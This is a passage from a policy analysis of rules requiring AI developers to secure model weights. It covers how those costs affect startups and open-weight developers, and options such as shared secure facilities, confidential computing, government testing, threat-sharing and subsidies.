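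The link between training operations and capability may be weakening. Developers increasingly improve models after the first large training run (pretraining) and let them use more computing power on each answer. A count of training operations doesn't include the computing power used to answer questions. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that the move to these methods will make regulation more diffuse and complex and bring new forms of competition.

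Lawmakers could also regulate the company as a whole. The debate is usually about whether to regulate models or their uses, and the Carnegie Endowment sees serious objections to both. Rules about use can't do much about theft, since thieves won't follow them. Company-wide rules seem to suit weight security better than they suit many other duties, because developers protect networks, buildings and staff rather than individual models. If OpenAI has ten models on the same secure network, it makes little sense to decide for each model whether the law requires security guards.

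A company test also lets legislators match the duty to the developer's ability to pay, which the number of operations doesn't measure well. The test's weakness is that a small company's weights can be as dangerous as a large one's.

Most American laws are therefore good for competition but leave gaps in security, because they apply only to large companies with large models. Alternatively, a law could use the model's capabilities to determine whether it needed protection, and the company's size to determine how quickly the developer had to comply and how much of the cost it had to bear. This would cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue without requiring it to meet the whole standard in 90 days.

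### Developers that publish their weights

The rules don't cover published weights, since nobody can protect weights that anyone may download. SB 53 covers unreleased weights, the FRONTIER Act covers nonpublic ones, and the EU's Code of Practice ends its security commitment once the developer has published the weights or securely deleted them. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai and Arcee all publish many of their models, so a weight-security law would cost them much less than it would cost a closed developer of the same size. They might still have to protect a model before its release.

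The claim that security rules exclude mid-sized competitors is much weaker for developers that release their weights. It applies mainly to newcomers that want to keep their weights secret and sell access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. These newcomers have to compete with incumbents that can spread the security cost over more revenue, and with open developers that pay almost none of it.

The exemption could also give a struggling developer a reason to publish its weights. If SL4 would cost it $43 million to $121 million a year and it expects to earn less than that from keeping the model secret, publishing is the cheaper choice. The public would then be worse off than after most thefts, since everyone, not just one thief, would have the weights. The FRONTIER Act only partly addresses this. It treats the release of a frontier model's weights as a substantial modification, so the developer has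 to publish a report that includes any risk assessments it made under its framework, but it doesn't have to prove that the release is safe.

A further exemption in the EU's code helps closed newcomers. The code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. A newcomer that is still catching up could therefore postpone most of its security spending until its model overtook the best open one. It would have to start preparing before then, because building a secure facility or hiring a specialist team takes time.

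## Shared secure facilities and public help

A small developer could rent space in a secure data centre, apply for space in a government-owned facility, or accept free testing and staff checks, rather than build all of its own protection. If these arrangements work, they weaken the critics' claim that entrants cannot bear the fixed cost of security, because several developers would share that cost.

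### How sharing changes the cost

Suppose n developers use one facility. Each pays

F/n + u + p

where F is the fixed cost of the facility, u is a fee that grows with use, and p is what the developer spends on securing its own staff and code.

For a developer that spends $333 million a year on AI, the midpoint of the earlier rough budget for SL4 was about $82 million, including about $79 million in fixed costs. If a shared facility could cover three quarters of the fixed costs, F would be about $59 million, p about $20 million and u about $3 million. The last column of the table shows the smallest developer that could survive, again assuming that it earns 15 cents per dollar of AI spending before security costs.

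| Users of the facility | Yearly security bill for each | Smallest viable developer's yearly AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $82 million | $560 million |
| 2 | $53 million | $350 million |
| 5 | $35 million | $230 million |
| 10 | $29 million | $185 million |
| 20 | $26 million | $160 million |

Most of the saving comes from the first few users. Going from one user to five saves each $47 million a year, while going from five to 20 saves only $9 million more. With five users, the smallest viable developer spends less than $333 million a year, the average at which the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties could begin. On these assumptions, nearly every developer with those duties could afford SL4.

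The three-quarters figure is a guess. If a shared facility could take over only half the fixed cost, five users would each pay about $50 million, and the smallest viable developer would spend about $340 million.

Developers can share guards, shielded rooms and a round-the-clock monitoring team. They can also share the hardened software through which researchers use the weights, as long as they all accept the same tools. A startup with an unusual training method might have to build its own software.

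Each developer using a shared facility still has to vet its own staff, protect its offices and laptops, check its code and track down spare copies of the weights. Sharing doesn't recover lost research time either, and it could add to the delay if the operator has to approve changes for many customers.

### Renting protection from a cloud provider

Cloud customers already share security costs in this way. A company that builds a service on a cloud approved by FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud services, can "inherit" many of the cloud's security controls. For example, the cloud provider guards the building, so the customer doesn't have to. The two share responsibility for other controls, such as login security, where the provider supplies the tool and the customer has to switch it on for every account. The customer handles the rest, including staff training. An assessor can rely on the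 provider's approval for the inherited controls and concentrate on the others.

A law on model weights could use the same method, but customers can inherit only what the provider's certificate covers. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security standards and found that several, including limits on output and monitoring of how software interacts with the weights, had no formal standard. Until someone writes those standards, each startup would have to design these measures itself and persuade a regulator that they were good enough. Mitch and colleagues want the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write the standards with industry's help.

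Renting also gets harder at higher security levels. At SL3, developers could share a building and its guards but not the machines that hold the weights. Developers can therefore inherit a provider's security at SL2 today and could plausibly do so at SL3, but SL4 would probably need a specialised provider.

Mitch and colleagues also outline an extension of FedRAMP that would authorise AI developers to sell to federal agencies. Its top tier would be equivalent to SL5. The programme would help startups more if it also certified companies that host other developers' models.

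### Keeping weights encrypted during use

A startup that rents machines normally has to trust the people who run them. Confidential computing reduces that need. The weights arrive encrypted, and the processor produces a signed report of which software it is running. A separate system checks the report and releases the decryption key only if the software is the approved version. The processor then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the cloud provider's administrators cannot read.

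This could let a startup rent from a competitor without handing over its model. The newest AI chips include the feature, but Mitch and colleagues note that nobody has used it at the scale needed to train and serve frontier models. They expect the largest data centres to hold millions of chips within a few years, and propose that government help pay for large-scale tests.

A newcomer may face less of this problem than an incumbent, because it can serve a few business customers from a small number of machines. But encryption doesn't stop the newcomer's employees from misusing approved software. It also doesn't replace guards, because someone with physical access could still tamper with the hardware.

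Customers also have trouble judging how strong a particular product is. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, has urged the US government to define assurance levels for "Confidential AI". A startup could then ask a provider for a given level without hiring someone who understands chip design.

### Secure data centres with government backing

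In a paper published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Nevo proposes government-owned SL5 data centres, starting with a feasibility study and small pilot facilities that run models but don't do the main training. The study would cover whether the government could convert existing buildings. Public-private partnerships would operate the full-scale sites, much as they operate the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

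The pilot facilities would do sensitive work for government clients and, in an emergency, house models that turned out after training to need the strongest protection. A startup could then train at SL3 and move its weights only if its model proved dangerous, which would be far cheaper than building at SL5 from the start. However, moving the weights would not help if a thief had already copied them during training.

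Nevo wrote the proposal for national security reasons, and it contains no plan for admitting startups or setting their fees. The national laboratories offer a precedent, since many of their large research facilities are free for scientists who will publish their results and charge companies the full cost of work they keep private. A secure data centre with the same policy could serve universities for free and still recover its costs from commercial developers.

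Some of Nevo's smaller proposals might help newcomers sooner. He wants the government to release some of its anti-tampering technology and help chipmakers build it into standard products, which startups also buy.

### Public research computing

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), an American programme, gives researchers computing power, data and models they could not otherwise afford. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot in January 2024. One part of the pilot, NAIRR Secure, was designed for research that needs privacy protection, such as work on medical records. Protecting sensitive data is a different task from stopping a state from stealing a frontier model.

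The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the broad discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would establish NAIRR in law. NAIRR would be open to researchers at American universities and nonprofits, and at companies less than seven years old with fewer than 500 employees. It would have a free tier, and users could pay for more.

All NAIRR users would have to meet minimum security requirements consistent with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. That framework helps an organisation manage its risks, but it doesn't specify which attackers it must be able to stop. The programme's managers could add stricter tiers and make NAIRR a secure place to store model weights, but the draft wouldn't require them to, so it doesn't guarantee even SL3.

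Its prospects are also uncertain. The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills, and Saxena reported that none had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Trump administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut the National Science Foundation's funding.

California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. SB 53 calls for a group of experts to design a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, and to report by 1 January 2027. That part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and it doesn't set a security level for the cluster. Researchers who needed a secure place to work with weights in 2026 could not rely on either programme.

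### Free testing and staff checks

Government teams that try to break into computer systems can imitate foreign intelligence services better than most private testers, because some of them use classified reports on how those services work. They can also spend longer on each test. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) spent eight months on one test of a federal agency, while Mitch and colleagues found that private tests typically last two or three months.

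Mitch and colleagues recommend offering frontier AI developers the free security tests that defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure can already get. In the rough SL4 budget, outside testing made up 7 or 8 per cent of the entrant's bill, so the direct saving would be modest. The quality of the test might matter more than the saving to a startup that could not otherwise find testers as experienced.

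But the government has few testers to offer. CISA lost some of its team in early 2025, and the 2027 budget proposal would cut its funding. Military teams have trouble keeping staff. Nevo proposes quarterly test attacks on "strategically important" AI systems, led by the National Security Agency and other agencies. If officials tested the most important systems first, incumbents would get most of the free help. A programme meant to help newcomers would have to reserve some places for them.

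Developers may also hesitate to show their weaknesses to the government, especially if a regulator might see the results. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises, in which the testers work openly with the developer's security staff. This seems particularly useful for a small team, because its members would learn from the testers.

The government could vet AI developers' staff in several ways. It could give researchers full security clearances, but only American citizens qualify. A narrower background check could include foreigners but would need new legal authority. Or developers could submit names to the government and receive a pass or fail for each, as chemical plants once did for terrorism checks. That programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to the plants.

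Background checks are a small part of an entrant's security costs, so free checks would save it little. The main benefit would be information that no private employer can get, such as signs that an applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service. But the agency that handles clearances already has a large backlog, and a startup could lose a good candidate while it waited. Databases can also be wrong, so an applicant who failed would need a way to appeal.

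### Sharing information about threats

When one developer discovers an attack, it can warn the others with little effort, and the warning may help most at a startup that has no threat analysts. If an intelligence agency learned that someone was sending fraudulent emails to AI companies, it could release a warning without the secret details. The companies could then check their systems for the same emails, and a lead agency could share what they found without naming them.

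Government warnings have often been late, vague or too numerous to use. One expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much technical data that companies could collect on their own, and too little information about which states are targeting them. In a 2019 survey of organisations that used threat information, only 17 per cent named industry sharing groups as their main source.

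In June 2026, an executive order directed federal agencies to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with voluntary help from industry (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The White House announced it in July as Gold Eagle (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It coordinates work on security problems that AI systems discover. Startups that use the affected software would benefit from faster repairs, but repairing software is only a small part of protecting weights.

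Competitors that share information also risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids them to coordinate against customers or rivals. In July 2026, Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. As Mills describes it, the bill would create a narrow antitrust exemption for AI developers that share information about threats. The sponsors say price fixing would remain illegal.

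The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 had already created an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange technical signs of an attack. The House discussion draft would extend that law from 2026 to 2035. The Banks–Schiff bill probably matters more for other threats, particularly distillation (training on a rival model's answers).

Distillation is also where the exemption could do the most harm to competition. If the leading developers shared lists of suspected distillers, they might all cut off the same startup at once. Congress could reduce this risk by protecting the exchange of evidence while leaving joint decisions about customers subject to antitrust law. It could also require any group that shares evidence to admit small developers on the same terms as large ones.

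Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked in September for a waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI developer Cohere, replied that the industry's calls for safety looked like a disguised anti-competitive scheme that would let dominant laboratories write the rules. His objection is stronger against joint standards, which can determine how a small developer spends its money, than against warnings about an attack, which help it know what to look for.

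### Subsidies and deadlines

A government could also help entrants pay for their own security. A tax credit for a percentage of security spending would mostly help incumbents. At the midpoints of the SL4 estimates, a 50 per cent credit would give the incumbent about $92 million a year and the entrant about $41 million. An entrant without profits might owe no tax and get nothing.

A fixed grant would favour small developers. A grant of $20 million a year would cover about a quarter of the entrant's SL4 bill and 11 per cent of the incumbent's. Legislators could limit it to developers with little revenue, or require recipients to repay it once they became profitable. Giving it to five newcomers would cost $100 million a year.

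Giving developers more time to comply costs taxpayers nothing, but it leaves the weights less protected in the meantime. Regulators could limit that risk by giving extra time only to developers that restrict the number of copies and keep them all in a certified facility.

The deadline for small developers could also depend on whether they can rent secure facilities. If a law required SL4 before anyone sold it as a service, every startup would have to build its own site. Legislators could instead have the compliance period for small developers begin only when at least two independent providers offered certified space. Incumbents can afford to build their own sites, so they would not have the same reason for delay.

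### A university group that wants to study weights

A university group of eight people, two of them foreign students, might want to know whether they can tell from a closed frontier model's inner workings when it is giving a false answer. They would need the weights, because customers see only the model's final answers. Running their own SL3 site might cost more than $10 million a year, which no ordinary research grant would cover.

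Academics would first need the developer's permission to examine a model's weights. The House draft would require large developers to give the maintainers of critical open-source software access to certain models for cybersecurity work. But using a model is different from examining its weights, and academics would benefit only if they also maintained such software. Amodei has promised outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees, which could help a university group only if Anthropic chose to admit it.

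With permission, the group could use a secure facility that already held a copy of the weights. The researchers would write their experiment at the university and test it on an open model. They would then send the code to the facility, whose staff would review it, run it there, and send back only the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project based at Northeastern University, similarly lets researchers study open models by sending experiments to a shared computer instead of running the models themselves. A version for closed models would need much stronger security.

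Because of the limit on outgoing data, the group would have to do its analysis inside the facility and take out charts and summary statistics, which are small. If the model has 100 layers and each layer produces 16,384 numbers per token, at two bytes each, a full record of the model's activity is about 3.3 megabytes per token. RAND's example limit of 1 gigabyte a month would let a researcher take out records for only about 300 tokens, less than a page of text.

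The costs would be manageable. At the SL4 rates assumed earlier, vetting eight people would cost $24,000 to $80,000. An engineer working half time to adapt the group's tools would cost $150,000 to $300,000, and 2,000 hours on 16 rented chips would cost $64,000. The total is about $240,000 to $440,000 before any fee for the facility.

If 20 users split a shared facility's $59 million fixed cost equally, each would owe about $3 million, which could still exclude a university group. The university could afford a place only if the fee depended on use, or if the developer or the public paid it.

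The two foreign students could not get American security clearances, so they would have to pass the narrower background check or work only on the open model. The group should also agree in advance on its right to publish. The facility has a good reason to check that a paper doesn't reveal weights or security details, but the developer shouldn't be able to block a result because it is embarrassing. A short deadline for the review and an outside person to settle disputes would help.

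An SL5 facility would suit this project badly. Its network would be isolated, so researchers could not send it code from the university, and Nevo would limit physical access to the vetted people needed to operate the site. A facility at SL3 or SL4 would serve academics better.

### Problems with sharing

The company that rents out secure computing may be a competitor. Amazon sells cloud computing and also builds its own Nova models, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes. Google also sells cloud computing, builds its own Gemini models and holds stakes in possible rivals. Such a provider could charge a startup more, give it worse service or learn from its orders when it was preparing a large training run. Encrypting the weights would not prevent the last of these, because the provider would still see the size of the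 order.

Many newcomers already rent from these companies, and a security rule could deepen that dependence. Corrigan's first policy goal for the AI market is more competition among computing providers. Officials could encourage this in secure computing by certifying smaller providers quickly, requiring published prices and making sure that customers can move their models elsewhere.

Representative Jayapal's proposed charter law would go further and stop a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems. Her outline doesn't explain how this would apply to particular companies. If a developer's own data centre counted as infrastructure, every developer would have to rent data centre capacity, including those that would rather control their own security.

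A facility that holds many models is also a more attractive target for thieves. As an invented example, suppose ten startups guard their own weights and each has a 5 per cent chance of theft in a year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is about 40 per cent. If all ten used a shared facility with a 2 per cent chance of a total breach, the chance of any theft would fall to 2 per cent, but a single breach could expose all ten models.

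The shared facility looks better for public safety, because one stolen model may do much of the harm that ten would. But a single breach that hit ten newcomers and spared the incumbents could be a disaster for competition. Operators could reduce this danger by giving each developer separate keys and machines, and by using more than one site.

The facility would also need stronger protection than any one user would need alone, because a state that would ignore one model might target ten. The extra protection would reduce the saving from sharing. Five newcomers sharing an SL4 facility would each pay about $35 million a year, slightly more than the highest estimate for a small developer's own SL3 site, so they would get better security but wouldn't save money.

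Someone also has to decide who gets a place in a shared facility. If the law required SL4 and the only affordable SL4 facility was full, its operator would in effect decide which startups could enter the market. This would recreate the problem with licensing, even if the law required no licence. Under the House draft, NAIRR would give priority to projects on AI safety and other public-interest topics when demand exceeded supply. That makes sense for research but gives little guidance on choosing between two commercial startups. A secure facility could reserve space for newcomers and use a lottery among those that qualified. Developers that applied but were turned away for lack of space could automatically get more time to comply.

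Public funding moves the cost of security to taxpayers, who may reasonably ask why they should pay to guard a private company's property. The best answer is that much of the harm from a theft would fall on the public. This justifies paying part of the cost with public money, especially for universities and for security research that anyone can use, but a profitable company should pay the full cost of its place in a shared facility.

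A startup that relied on free public testing or a subsidised facility could lose that help in a single budget year and would still have to obey the law. A multi-year contract would make the help more dependable, and legislators could suspend the stricter security requirements for small developers if the government withdrew the service they needed to meet them.
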